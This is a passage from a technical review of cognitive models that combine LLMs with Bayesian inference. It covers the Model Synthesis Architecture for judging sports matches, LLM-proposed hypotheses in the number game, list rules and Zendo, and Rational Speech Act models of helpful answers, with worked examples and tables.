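When a model lets effort vary between matches, a fluke, such as a single loss by an athlete who otherwise wins, has less effect on its estimate of that athlete's strength. Suppose Ana beats Ben three times and then loses to him once. In the simple program above, with both healthy, only equal strength can explain these results, so the probability that Ana is strong falls from 0.90 after the wins to 0.50 after the loss. Now suppose that each athlete has a one-in-five chance of slacking in any match, and that slacking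 halves their pull. The probability that Ana is strong then falls only from 0.88 to 0.66, because low effort partly explains her loss. The probability that she slacked in that match rises from 0.20 to 0.57.

Twenty other participants acted as commentators for Experiment 3 and wrote details that would change their own prediction of a match. Wong and colleagues narrowed 81 comments to nine by excluding participants who had not shifted their own predictions in the requested direction and choosing comments that described one event or trait of one athlete. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can incorporate one new consideration at a time, which is easier than handling whatever might come up in conversation.

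The LLM in the MSA was Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model from Meta. Wong and colleagues simulated ten participants for each scenario, each with its own program. They compared the MSA with three alternatives. One was a program written by hand for each sport, which they used only in Experiments 1 and 2 because it has no variables for new facts. The other two used Llama without a program: one answered directly, and the other first reasoned step by step in text.

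### How the researchers measured fit

Participants answered each question by clicking five times on a scale from 0 to 100. They could put all five clicks in one place if they were sure, or spread them out if they were not. The linking hypothesis is that the clicks are five samples from what the person believes.

Wong and colleagues used two main measures. R² is the square of the correlation between the model's average answers and people's. The Wasserstein distance compares whole distributions. Imagine each distribution as a pile of earth along the scale. The distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by how far it moves. For answers in equal-sized buckets along a scale, it is

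distance = bucket width × sum over buckets of |cumulative share of people − cumulative share of model|

Suppose half of people's clicks fall at 20 and half at 80. A model that puts everything at 50 has the right average, but all of its probability has to move 30 points to match the clicks, so the earth mover's distance is 30. A model that puts half at 30 and half at 90 is 10 points too high on average, but its distance is only 10 because it reproduces the split in opinion. Total variation distance, which Wong and colleagues used as a check, measures only how much the distributions overlap, so both models would get the worst possible score.

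To judge how well a model could fit the data, they also repeatedly split the participants into random halves and compared the two halves. A model can't be expected to agree with people much better than people agree among themselves.

### Results

In all three experiments, the MSA's average answers correlated well with people's, and its agreement with people was generally within the range of agreement between two halves of the participants. The Wasserstein and total variation distances showed the same pattern. The LLM's programs also accounted for people's judgements roughly as well as the hand-written ones did. This result is the most useful for modellers because it suggests that an LLM can do much of the specification they used to do themselves.

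The human data were noisy, so the range of agreement between halves was wide, and a model could fall within it without being especially accurate. Tenenbaum, who took part in the research, still calls the approach preliminary.

Without a program, Llama's answers were generally further from people's. Its direct and step-by-step answers often resembled each other more than they resembled human answers. The gap between Llama and people was largest in Experiment 3, where the scenarios included new facts. It was also larger for canoe racing than for tug-of-war, although the two sports have nearly the same causal structure. Wong and colleagues suggest that Llama may have done better on the tug-of-war problems because similar ones have appeared in many publications and were in its training data.

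The biathlon results do not fit this explanation well. The researchers had chosen biathlon as the sport that would be most novel to participants, yet Llama alone did about as well on it as the symbolic models. Familiarity with published problems may partly explain how well an LLM does without a program, but something else must also affect it.

Llama also sometimes seemed to let one surprising result outweigh all the others. In one canoe-racing scenario, teams with athlete A usually beat teams with athlete C but lost once. People judged C to be weaker than average, but both versions of Llama rated C as particularly strong and predicted that C's team would win a new race against A's. Wong and colleagues noticed several cases like this but describe the analysis as tentative. A program with explicit variables for strength and effort is less prone to this mistake, for the reason shown in the Ana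 and Ben example.

However, the comparison was not quite even. The MSA's prompts included complete worked examples from the other two sports, with background descriptions, dependency graphs and programs, as well as examples about diving and an exam. When the MSA had to write a tug-of-war program, it had already received a canoe-racing program with almost the same structure. Llama without a program received only the scenario, the instructions for participants and directions on how to answer. The step-by-step version shows that extra reasoning in text does not close the gap by itself, but some of the MSA's advantage may come from the worked examples rather than from running a program. One way to find out would be to give Llama the same examples and background descriptions and have it answer in words.

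### What the MSA got wrong

The MSA at first had trouble representing changes over time. Comments often described a change partway through a tournament, such as an athlete who was fast until he rolled his ankle in the fourth match. The LLM could recombine elements from the example programs, but it could not invent a way to represent "before" and "after". The MSA could model such changes only after Wong and colleagues added an example with an ordering of events to the prompt, so a person still supplied this part of the model by hand.

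Its programs were also too similar to one another. Experiments 1 and 2 used the same patterns of results and differed mainly in how much they explained about each sport. The R² between the MSA's answers in the two experiments was as follows:

| Type of question | Tug-of-war | Canoe racing | Biathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Effort or accuracy | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| New match | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

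People's answers also correlated between the experiments, but less closely, especially in canoe racing. When the background was brief, people seem to have filled the gaps in their own ways, while the LLM filled them in much the same way each time. Wong and colleagues report that the examples in the prompt often influenced the LLM too strongly. The simulated participants differ too little to represent individual people, which matters for a theory in which each person builds their own model of a situation.

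The MSA's distributions also had the wrong shape. People's clicks formed sharp peaks, usually near the values to which the program assigned the highest probability, while the MSA's distributions were smoother and less certain. Llama alone produced sharp peaks, but often in the wrong places. The peaks may be partly an artefact of the method, since people and Llama gave five answers per question, while each program supplied up to 1,000 samples. With so few answers, a person whose beliefs matched the program's distribution might still look more certain. Wong and colleagues suggest that a closer mixture of neural and symbolic methods, or an algorithm that draws more samples near the peaks, might match people better.

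Another limit is that the participants' clicks record only their conclusions, whereas Wong and colleagues present the MSA as an account at Marr's algorithmic level, which concerns how people reach conclusions. The researchers propose to look at reaction times, which could show whether people take longer when a new fact forces them to extend their model.

### Newer language models

Llama-3.1-70B is now an old and fairly weak LLM. Wong and colleagues expected leading reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, to do better on these tasks without a program, but also to write better programs inside the MSA. The gap between the MSA and an LLM alone could therefore shrink or grow, and experiments with a 2024 model cannot show which.

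In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) tested a much stronger LLM, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used a procedure based on the MSA to produce nearly 15,000 scenarios about sports, healthcare and general topics, with a program for each. They made these mainly as training material, but also checked how closely existing LLMs agreed with the programs' answers. Gemini's average error was larger than that of Llama-3-8B, a far smaller and older model. Averaging 100 of Gemini's answers narrowed the gap but did not close it.

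So greater general ability does not seem to make an LLM's direct answers match probabilistic inference. However, this comparison treated the programs' answers as correct, although an LLM had chosen some of the programs' assumptions. Gemini's answers might have differed because it reasoned badly about uncertainty, or because it made different assumptions about, say, how much athletes vary. The error does not show whether Gemini's answers or the programs' were closer to people's.

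Zhang and colleagues wrote their programs in Pyro, a language based on Python, because LLMs tend to write Python more reliably than WebPPL, the language of the original MSA. On matching scenarios, their programs gave answers close to those of the published MSA programs, so the results do not seem to depend much on the choice of programming language. However, the two procedures share the same basic design, so they could also make the same mistakes.

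*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) extends the approach beyond sports. Its models represent hypotheses in a mixture of ordinary language and code, so they can keep some ideas informal and make others exact. They also alternate between drawing conclusions and seeking new information, whereas participants in the Model Olympics received all the evidence at once. Across a range of tasks, these models fitted human data better than specialized models designed for each experiment. LLMs alone did not reproduce people's behaviour on the same tasks.

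## Language models that propose hypotheses for Bayesian inference

In the Model Synthesis Architecture, an LLM writes a program for one situation, and inference then runs inside that program. An LLM can also propose explanations for a set of examples, while Bayes' rule determines how probable each one is. Cognitive scientists have used such models to study how people learn rules and concepts. Models of conversation similarly use LLMs to propose utterances and goals.

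### Why exact inference is out of reach

Bayes' rule requires summing over every hypothesis. In the number game, a concept is a set of numbers between 1 and 100, and there are 2^100 such sets, or about 10^30. Tenenbaum's model makes the sum manageable by including only 5,084 of them, but it can't learn any of the others.

Modellers who want a richer set of hypotheses often define a small programming language and treat every program in it as a hypothesis. The number of programs grows exponentially with their length. For example, 20 basic operations can form about 10 trillion sequences of ten operations. Almost all are useless, so a search that makes random changes takes a long time to find a good one. The model in *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning* (2023) ran three searches of 100,000 steps for each set of examples.

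People seem to learn some rules too quickly for that. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) suggested that what people already know may guide which hypotheses they consider and how they evaluate them.

Before LLMs, researchers trained special networks to guide a model by proposing hypotheses. Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*, trained one such network, RobustFill, for three days on about 1.6 million random programs. DreamCoder (2021) trains its proposal network on problems it generates itself. These networks propose programs only in the language they were trained on, whereas an LLM can propose hypotheses in ordinary English without further training.

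### Importance sampling

Suppose the hidden program in the number game, drawing numbers as before, has produced 30 and 60, and there are three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of 30 and 60 | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 10 | 0.45 | 1/10 × 1/10 = 0.01 | 0.0045 | 0.285 |
| Even numbers | 0.45 | 1/50 × 1/50 = 0.0004 | 0.00018 | 0.011 |
| Multiples of 30 | 0.10 | 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.111 | 0.0111 | 0.704 |

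Importance sampling approximates the posteriors without going through every hypothesis:

1. Draw some hypotheses from the proposer.
2. Give each one a weight: prior × likelihood / proposal probability.
3. Divide each weight by the total, so that the weights add up to one.
4. Use the weights as posteriors when predicting whether another number belongs to the concept.

The division in step 2 corrects for the proposer generating some hypotheses more often than others. Suppose it suggests multiples of 10 with probability 0.6, even numbers with 0.3 and multiples of 30 with 0.1. Their weights are 0.0075, 0.0006 and 0.111. In ten draws, the hypotheses should come up about six times, three times and once, so their total weights are 0.045, 0.0018 and 0.111. These are in the same proportions as the true posteriors.

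However, one draw out of ten now carries 70% of the weight, which makes the estimate unreliable. The usual measure of this problem is

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Ten draws from this proposer are worth only about two draws from the true posterior. There is also a 35% chance that ten draws will not include "multiples of 30", in which case "multiples of 10" wrongly gets a probability of 0.96. The weights don't show the error, because they add up to one either way. Fifty draws reduce the chance of missing the best hypothesis to 0.5%, but no number of draws will help if the proposer can't generate it.

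### The first tests with LLMs

*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) used LLMs to propose hypotheses. In the number game, the LLM Codex completed English descriptions of the hidden concept and then translated each one into Python. Running the code showed which numbers fit the description.

Importance sampling requires the probability of each proposal, which was not available for the strongest LLMs of the time. Ellis therefore removed duplicates and weighted each remaining hypothesis by prior × likelihood alone. In the example above, this gives the exact posteriors once the LLM has proposed every hypothesis. But the hypotheses are sentences, so different wordings of the same concept count as separate hypotheses. If the LLM also proposed "numbers ending in 0", and this had the same prior as "multiples of 10", the total probability of that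 set would rise from 0.285 to 0.44.

The human data were the average ratings of eight people. After Ellis tuned the prior to some of these ratings, the model fitted the held-out ratings very closely with 50 to 100 proposals, though it could still learn from the same people's ratings of other numbers. DreamCoder fitted worse with 10,000 hypotheses, and GPT-4's direct answers were quite unlike people's. The fit was also poor when the model generated descriptions without using the example numbers, so a good fit required proposals based on those numbers. Lake and colleagues instead made inference in this game fast by training a network to imitate Tenenbaum's model.

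Ellis also modelled how 1,596 people learned 112 logical concepts about coloured shapes. With 100 proposed hypotheses for each batch of examples, the model accounted for 81% of the variance in people's responses. A conventional program search fitted the responses slightly worse, even with about a billion steps.

That search used 28 basic operations chosen for these concepts, and it could not represent "shapes with the majority colour" or "shapes with the least common colour". Sixteen new participants learned both quickly. The LLM-based model correctly predicted that people would learn the first after two batches. It needed four batches for the second, while people needed three.

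### Sequential Monte Carlo

Importance sampling uses all the evidence at once, while people usually receive it piece by piece. Sequential Monte Carlo instead keeps a small pool of hypotheses, called particles, and revises the pool after each new example.

In *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues (2024) developed a version that uses an LLM to make the revisions. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues applied it to a wider range of tasks, mainly using GPT-4. Each of their hypotheses has an English description and a Python program. The prior favours short descriptions, and the likelihood depends on whether the program's output matches the examples.

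The model goes through these steps for each new example:

1. The LLM receives hypotheses from the current pool along with the new example and suggests revisions. In the 2024 version, it revised only the hypotheses that explained the data worst.
2. The model adds the revisions to the old hypotheses and draws a new pool from this list, with equal probability for each entry.
3. It gives each hypothesis in the new pool a weight.
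4. It draws again in proportion to the weights, so strong hypotheses may appear several times and weak ones tend to disappear.

The weight in step 3 is

weight of h = average over old hypotheses hᵢ of [wᵢ × S′(h) × r / S(hᵢ)] / q(h)

Here wᵢ is the weight of the old hypothesis hᵢ, and S(hᵢ) is its prior × likelihood before the new example. S′(h) is the prior × likelihood of h with the new example included, q(h) is the probability of drawing h from the list, and r is the probability of going back from h to hᵢ.

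Most of this formula cancels out when the model makes the weights add up to one. The old weights and scores are the same for every h, r is the same for all sentences up to a maximum length, and q(h) is the same for everything on the list. Each weight is therefore proportional to the prior × likelihood of h, as in Ellis's shortcut.

This also removes the need to know the LLM's own probabilities, because the LLM only supplies the list of hypotheses. But any hypothesis not on the list gets a probability of zero. Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues prove that the weights are correct on average, but this can hold only for hypotheses that the model has some chance of drawing.

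A small pool of hypotheses also makes it harder to recover from a misleading start. Suppose the third number in the example is 50, which rules out "multiples of 30" and raises the probability of "multiples of 10" to 0.99. A model that drew five hypotheses from the earlier posterior has a 17% chance of holding only copies of "multiples of 30". In that case, it depends on the LLM to suggest "multiples of 10" again. With 20 hypotheses, the chance that all of them are "multiples of 30" is below 0.1%.

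### Learning rules for lists

Rule and colleagues studied 250 rules that turn one list of numbers into another. Each rule had 11 trials, in which participants saw an input list, typed the output they expected, and then saw the correct output. One easy rule repeats every element, so [1, 3, 9, 7] becomes [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7]. Nearly everyone learned it within three examples. A harder rule outputs the third, second and first elements, then the number 4, then the fifth and seventh elements, so [7, 9, 0, 2, 6, 8, 3, 4, 6] becomes [0, 9, 7, 4, 6, 3]. About half of participants never learned it.

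Rule and colleagues also built a search program for these tasks. Its language included high-level moves, such as comparing several examples and replacing the parts that differ with a variable. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues compared their model with this program on all 250 rules. With five proposals for each new example, their model predicted which rules people found hard much better than the program did with 500,000. On 100 easier rules, their model matched the course of people's learning best for 70 of them. The search program and a version of the LLM model that used importance sampling each matched it best for about half of the other 30.

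The contrast between 5 and 500,000 exaggerates the difference. Rule and colleagues designed their program's language for the 100 easier rules. On those rules, the program's learning rate stayed within the human range even with 20 search steps per example. The full set of 250 uses a much richer language, so the comparison mainly shows that the LLM can propose a wider range of rules.

A proposal also takes much more work than a search step, because it requires a huge network that has already learned from human text and code, including code that performs the same operations on lists. The 250 rules were publicly available online too. Rule and colleagues found that Codex's performance hardly changed when they gave it new examples of the rules, but this test would not detect whether an LLM had already learned the rules themselves.

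Five proposals is a realistic number for a person, though. Three quarters of responses took less than 30 seconds. Rule and colleagues estimate that if considering one hypothesis takes half a second to a second, even slow responders may have time for only about 30 to 60.

### Order effects and distraction

The order of examples affects what people learn. Participants in the number game who see 30, 31 and 33, followed by 24, 21, 36 and 39, tend to settle on "numbers around 30" and stay with it, although the later numbers suggest multiples of 3. If 31 comes near the end instead, they settle on multiples of 3 and ignore the exception. An ideal Bayesian model would reach the same conclusion in both cases, because the product of the likelihoods doesn't depend on the order of the examples.

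Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues reproduced this effect with a pool of 70 hypotheses. Their model fitted the human data better than a 2017 model that Thaker and colleagues built for this task, which used 130 hypotheses. Participants who had to memorize three other numbers at the same time held on to their early guesses more strongly. Reducing the model's pool from 70 hypotheses to 20 had the same effect.

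This supports the idea that people consider only a few hypotheses at a time, but the evidence for using an LLM here is weaker. The earlier model, which had no LLM, also simulated distraction with a smaller pool (70 instead of 130). In *Rational approximations to rational models*, Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro (2010) had already found that a similar method with a single particle described human category learning well. The model in *Bootstrapping compositional generalization with cache-and-reuse* (2023) accounts for order effects differently, by storing parts of earlier solutions for later use. The LLM does remove the need to specify the possible concepts in advance. Because the researchers chose the pool sizes, the model explains the direction of the distraction effect better than its strength.

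### Zendo

Zendo is a game about finding a hidden rule, such as "there is a small blue block". Players first see an arrangement of coloured blocks that follows the rule. They then build seven arrangements, and after each one they learn whether it follows the rule. Finally, they judge eight new arrangements, four of which follow it. The human data come from 30 people who each played with ten rules.

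Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues compared a version of their model with hard rules, where one contradictory result eliminates a hypothesis, to a version with fuzzy rules, which allow exceptions. In the fuzzy version, an arrangement has on average a 70% chance of success if it obeys the rule and a 10% chance if it breaks it. If an arrangement with a red block fails, the rule "there is a red block" has a likelihood of 0.3, while a rule that predicted the failure has a likelihood of 0.9. This triples the odds of the second rule relative to the first, but the first remains possible.

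The last column of the table shows how well each model predicted people's accuracy on each rule, separately for arrangements that followed the rule and those that did not.

| Player | Average score out of 8 | R² with people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.26 | |
| LLM alone | 4.60 | 0.25 |
| Model with fuzzy rules | 5.35 | 0.57 |
| Model with hard rules | 6.55 | 0.10 |

The most accurate model was therefore not the most human-like. Fuzzy rules also fit well only with sequential inference, and the R² fell to 0.05 when the model processed all the evidence at once. For individual arrangements, the best model's R² was only 0.35, so it leaves much of what people did unexplained.

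The log-likelihood of the human answers was −1,479 for the fuzzy model and −1,539 for the best model from the study that collected the data. This is a good result for a model whose parameters the researchers did not fit to these answers, but they did use human behaviour to guide some of its design. The model became more human-like when they told the LLM not to propose negative rules, such as "there is no green block", and when they used different error rates for arrangements that obey the rule and those that break it. They also chose different priors for different tasks. Doubling the length of a description divides its prior by four in Zendo and by two in the list tasks, while in the number game each extra word divides it by about 2.7.

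They also collected data on a new rule, "the majority of blocks is red", which the earlier model's language could not express. Both the 20 participants and the LLM-based model learned it 30 to 40% of the time.

The model's fit to people improved as it made more LLM calls, then got worse. Both papers interpret this as a sign of bounded rationality, meaning that people reason sensibly with limited mental resources. The scores do not quite match this interpretation. If extra computation made the model too accurate to resemble people, its score should keep rising. With fuzzy rules, the score was 5.11 with one call per round, 5.35 with five and 5.28 with ten, so something other than greater accuracy must have reduced the fit.

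### Choosing an experiment

Zendo players also have to decide what to build. The model chooses the experiment with the highest expected information gain, which is the average amount by which the result will change its beliefs. When every hypothesis predicts a definite yes or no, this is

expected gain = −p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p)

where p is the probability of a yes. The maximum is 1 bit, when yes and no are equally likely. In the number game after 30 and 60, a learner could ask about these numbers:

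| Question | Hypotheses that predict yes | Probability of yes | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is 90 in the set? | All three | 1 | 0 bits |
| Is 52 in the set? | Even numbers | 0.01 | 0.09 bits |
| Is 50 in the set? | Multiples of 10, even numbers | 0.30 | 0.88 bits |

The best question is about 50, because it separates the two leading hypotheses. However, the model can calculate the gain only for hypotheses in its pool. If the LLM never proposes multiples of 30, the remaining hypotheses both predict that 50 is in the set, so a question about 50 has an expected gain of zero. The model would select 52 instead, for an expected gain of 0.24 bits. If the true concept is multiples of 30, the answer is no, and the model assigns probability 1 to multiples of 10. A gap in the proposals can therefore also prevent the model from selecting the question that would reveal the error.

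In the Zendo tests, an LLM suggested experiments, and the model calculated the expected information gain of each one. With hard rules, this gave an average score of 6.55, compared with 5.84 for random experiments and 4.72 when the LLM chose the experiment by itself. With ten candidates to choose from, the model scored 6.55 whether they came from the LLM or from a random generator that the researchers had written, so the benefit came from calculating the information gain.

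Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues also used expected information gain to choose a shopping assistant's questions. These questions narrowed down the customer's choice better than questions from an LLM alone. The assistant worked with a fixed list of products, and the researchers did not compare its questions with the ones people ask.

### LLMs without Bayesian inference

Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues argue that LLMs alone do poorly on the list tasks and Zendo because these tasks require a learner to track uncertainty and think longer about harder problems, and an LLM's training does not ensure that it will do so.

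The Zendo comparison used GPT-4 Turbo, and today's LLMs are much stronger. They may well solve more of these tasks directly, but a model can solve a task without learning it as people do. The hard-rule model, for example, was better than people at Zendo but was a poor model of them. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues leave open whether future LLMs could learn to imitate sound probabilistic inference by themselves.

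They avoided reasoning models, partly because human associative learning seems more like predicting text than like the later training these models receive. This is a weak reason to prefer GPT-4, because its developer had also trained it further, to follow instructions and give answers people liked. An LLM trained only to predict text would be closer to their description of human associative learning.

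The other reason is that Bayesian inference needs many plausible hypotheses, while reasoning models are trained to produce one answer that earns a reward. There is good evidence that this training reduces variety. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that a model's solutions to mathematics problems had an average of 15.6 distinct openings before such training and 3.2 afterwards. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model solved slightly more problems (68.3% against 66.8%), though the paper does not establish that the loss of variety was the cause. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) counted distinct solution strategies, rather than openings that may differ only in wording, and also found fewer after training, even with methods designed to preserve variety.

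This loss can be avoided. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, trained a model on solutions, half in words and half in code. When each problem came with only one kind of solution, the model's success over many attempts first rose and then fell sharply, but when each problem came with both kinds, it fell only slightly. Forcing the trained model to vary its opening words recovered part of the loss, so some solutions had become less likely without disappearing. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) describes a different training objective, and a model trained with it did better over 256 attempts than the original model.

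In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how many of the hypotheses consistent with some data an LLM can find. This is closer to what a Bayesian model needs than success over many attempts at a mathematics problem, where one correct answer is enough. In one task, the LLM is told which columns of a grid contain blocks when seen from above, and has to propose different arrangements that fit. If each stack can be up to three blocks high, five occupied columns allow 3^5 = 243 arrangements.

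LLMs often proposed valid arrangements but returned to the same few. Chen and colleagues show why more draws may not help much. If K hypotheses share a proportion α of the proposer's probability, then N draws will find on average at most

K + N × (1 − α)

distinct valid hypotheses. For example, if ten of the 243 arrangements have 99% of the probability, 100 draws will find no more than 11 on average.

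However, reasoning models generally found more of the valid hypotheses than other LLMs. This can happen even if their proposals are less varied. An LLM that makes five different proposals that all fit the data contributes more to Bayesian inference than one that makes 30, of which three fit. The reasoning models were not compared with otherwise identical models that lacked reasoning training, so their advantage may come from greater general ability. Still, the result undermines the claim that reasoning models make worse proposers. A direct test would put the same LLM, before and after reasoning training, into the same Bayesian model and compare both versions with human data.

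An LLM that proposes hypotheses for a cognitive model should also miss the hypotheses that people miss. If it found every rule, it would be a poor model of the participants who never worked out the harder list rule. So far, researchers have mostly compared models with people's accuracy and predictions. Rule and colleagues also asked participants to describe the rule they thought the computer was using, so researchers could use these descriptions to check whether an LLM proposes the same wrong rules.

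## Language models that judge usefulness and truth in conversation

Models of conversation use LLMs to evaluate possibilities as well as propose them. A program can check whether an LLM's proposed rule for a list of numbers fits the examples, but not whether an iced coffee would please someone who asked for iced tea.

### The Rational Speech Act model

These models extend the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. It makes precise an idea of the philosopher Paul Grice, that speakers choose words to help their listeners, and listeners work out what a helpful speaker must have meant. To keep the two from reasoning about each other forever, the model starts with an imaginary listener who takes words literally:

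- Literal listener: L0(o | u) ∝ (1 if u is true of o, otherwise 0) × P(o)
- Pragmatic speaker: S1(u | o) ∝ exp(α × [log L0(o | u) − cost of u])
- Pragmatic listener: L1(o | u) ∝ S1(u | o) × P(o)

Here o is the object the speaker has in mind, u is the utterance, and P(o) is the prior probability that the speaker would refer to o. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the values in each line still have to be scaled to add up to one. The second line is a softmax that gives higher probability to utterances that would lead the literal listener to the right object and take little effort to say. The third line is Bayes' rule, with the speaker as the likelihood.

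The tutorial *Introducing the Rational Speech Act framework* applies the model to a game with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker may use only one word. With α = 1, no costs and equal priors, the speaker chooses each word in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would pick the right object:

| Word | Literal listener picks | Speaker means blue square | Speaker means blue circle | Speaker means green square |
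|---|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | Either blue object, 1/2 each | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| "square" | Either square, 1/2 each | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| "circle" | Blue circle | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| "green" | Green square | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

A speaker who means the blue circle says "circle" with probability 2/3, because "circle" is twice as likely to succeed as "blue". A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" compares the entries in the first row and picks the blue square with probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 3/5. Although "blue" is true of both objects, the listener favors the square because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle". With α = 3, the speaker says "circle" with probability 8/9, and the listener picks the blue square with probability 0.82.

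*Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) reviews experiments in which participants divided $100 among the possible answers in such games. The average bets correlated strongly with the model's predictions. In games that required more rounds of reasoning about the other person, participants tended to do no better than chance. Most later tests concern listeners, because real speakers, unlike the model, often say more than they need to.

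### From naming objects to answering questions

Whether an answer is helpful depends on why someone asked the question. *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* describes an experiment by Herbert Clark in which callers asked liquor-store employees, "Does a fifth of Jim Beam cost more than $5?" Employees were more likely to give the price if the caller had first said that they wanted to buy some bourbon, and more likely to answer just "yes" or "no" if the caller had said that they had $5 to spend.

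Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2025), in *Relevant answers to polar questions*, extended RSA to such cases. In their model of the café, the barista reasons as follows:

1. A literal barista would answer only "yes" or "no".
2. A customer with a particular goal asks whichever question is likely to get the most useful literal answer.
3. The customer's question is therefore evidence about their goal, and the real barista uses Bayes' rule to infer it: P(goal | question) ∝ P(question | goal) × P(goal).
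4. The barista chooses a reply that is useful on average, given the probabilities of the different goals.

A customer who wanted soda would probably have asked for soda, so asking about iced tea suggests that the customer wants it. The next table uses figures from a simplified version of the model in Linglib, a library of linguistic models written as formal code. Customers who ask for iced tea are assumed to be five times as likely to want it as to want any one of the other drinks. The remaining numbers are ratings, from 0 to 100, of how happy each customer would be with the best drink the reply offers.

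| Customer wants | Probability | "We have iced coffee" | "We have soda" | "We have Chardonnay" | Names all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iced tea | 5/8 | 57 | 36 | 24 | 57 |
| Iced coffee | 1/8 | 95 | 38 | 25 | 95 |
| Soda | 1/8 | 40 | 95 | 26 | 95 |
| Chardonnay | 1/8 | 25 | 25 | 96 | 96 |
| Expected usefulness | | 56 | 42 | 33 | 71 |

Naming all three drinks is the most useful reply, because each customer can then choose their favourite. The reason not to do so is effort. The other two drinks together add about 16 points, so the barista should mention only the iced coffee if each extra drink costs more than about 8 points. The full score of a reply is

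score = β × expected usefulness + (1 − β) × information − w × cost

and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The information term measures how much the reply teaches the customer about what is in stock, whether or not they can use it.

Linglib gives a fitted β of 0.96 for questions like the one about iced tea, so usefulness explains the answers almost entirely. But β was only 0.29 in a related experiment that varied the reason for the question. In one vignette, a friend asks for a blanket, and the best substitute is a sleeping bag if the blanket is for a sleepover but bubble wrap if it is for wrapping a mirror. The difference between the two values makes it hard to treat β as a stable property of how people answer questions.

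### Human answers and a measure of fit

The human data for the café study come from *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wrote 30 vignettes, each with a best alternative to the requested item, a similar but less useful one and an unrelated one. Each of the 162 participants typed free answers to four vignettes, and the researchers then sorted the answers by hand. The last column shows the hand-built model's predictions, taken from Linglib.

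| Alternatives mentioned | People | Hand-built model |
|---|---|---|
| Best one (iced coffee) | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| None | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Similar one (soda) | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| All three | 0.10 | Under 0.01 |
| Unrelated one (Chardonnay) | 0.00 | Under 0.01 |

To compare such columns, Tsvilodub and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). For two distributions P and Q, let M be their average. Then

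JSD(P, Q) = ½ × sum over i of Pᵢ × log2(Pᵢ / Mᵢ) + ½ × sum over i of Qᵢ × log2(Qᵢ / Mᵢ)

The JSD is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. It stays finite even when an answer has zero probability in one distribution, which matters here because almost nobody offered the Chardonnay. The two columns above have a JSD of about 0.04. A baseline that gives each of the five kinds of answer a probability of 0.2 has a JSD of 0.154 from the human answers. The café study reports how much each model improves on this baseline, so a perfect model would score 0.154.

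The JSD in this study compares overall proportions. A model could get these right while offering the best alternative in different vignettes from people.

### Replacing the hand-set parts one at a time

The hand-built model took a lot of work to specify. For the utilities alone, 453 people rated how happy someone who wanted one item would be with another. Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced the hand-set parts with GPT-4o-mini, a small LLM from OpenAI, and ran each version five times.

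| Parts supplied by the LLM | Result |
|---|---|
| Utilities | Ratings close to people's |
| Truth judgements | Too many unrelated alternatives |
| Truth judgements and utilities | Too many unrelated alternatives |
| Truth of "yes" and "no" only, and utilities | Too many replies that list everything, slightly too few that name the best alternative |
| Truth judgements, utilities and goals | About as many replies naming the best alternative as in the full hybrid |
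| Full hybrid: all of these, plus questions and replies | One of the two best fits |
| Full hybrid, but the LLM directly estimates how likely the question is for each goal | One of the two best fits |
| The same, but the LLM is not told the goal | Similar and unrelated alternatives slightly harder to tell apart |
| Everything, in a single prompt with a worked example | Worse fit than the two versions above |

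Most versions that broke the task into steps came close to the hand-built model. The two best versions matched it or did slightly better. Versions that used the LLM for only some parts generally did slightly worse, though the fit tended to improve as the LLM took over more parts.

The result was less clear for Qwen-2.5-32B, an LLM with downloadable weights. Some versions that used Qwen as an evaluator fitted about as well as the hand-built model, but the fit worsened when Qwen also proposed goals. Qwen often failed to follow the required output format, and Tsvilodub and colleagues could not report a result for the full hybrid.

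### Why usefulness was easier to judge than truth

For the utilities, the LLM received the same instructions as the human raters and rated how happy someone who wanted iced tea would be with, for example, soda. GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with people's at 0.92, and Qwen's at 0.93. For the vignettes with varying reasons, Tsvilodub, Franke and Hawkins report an R² of 0.87 in *Modeling Decision Problems for Relevant Answers to Polar Questions*. People write a great deal about what they like and what they would accept instead, so an LLM has plenty of relevant text to learn from.

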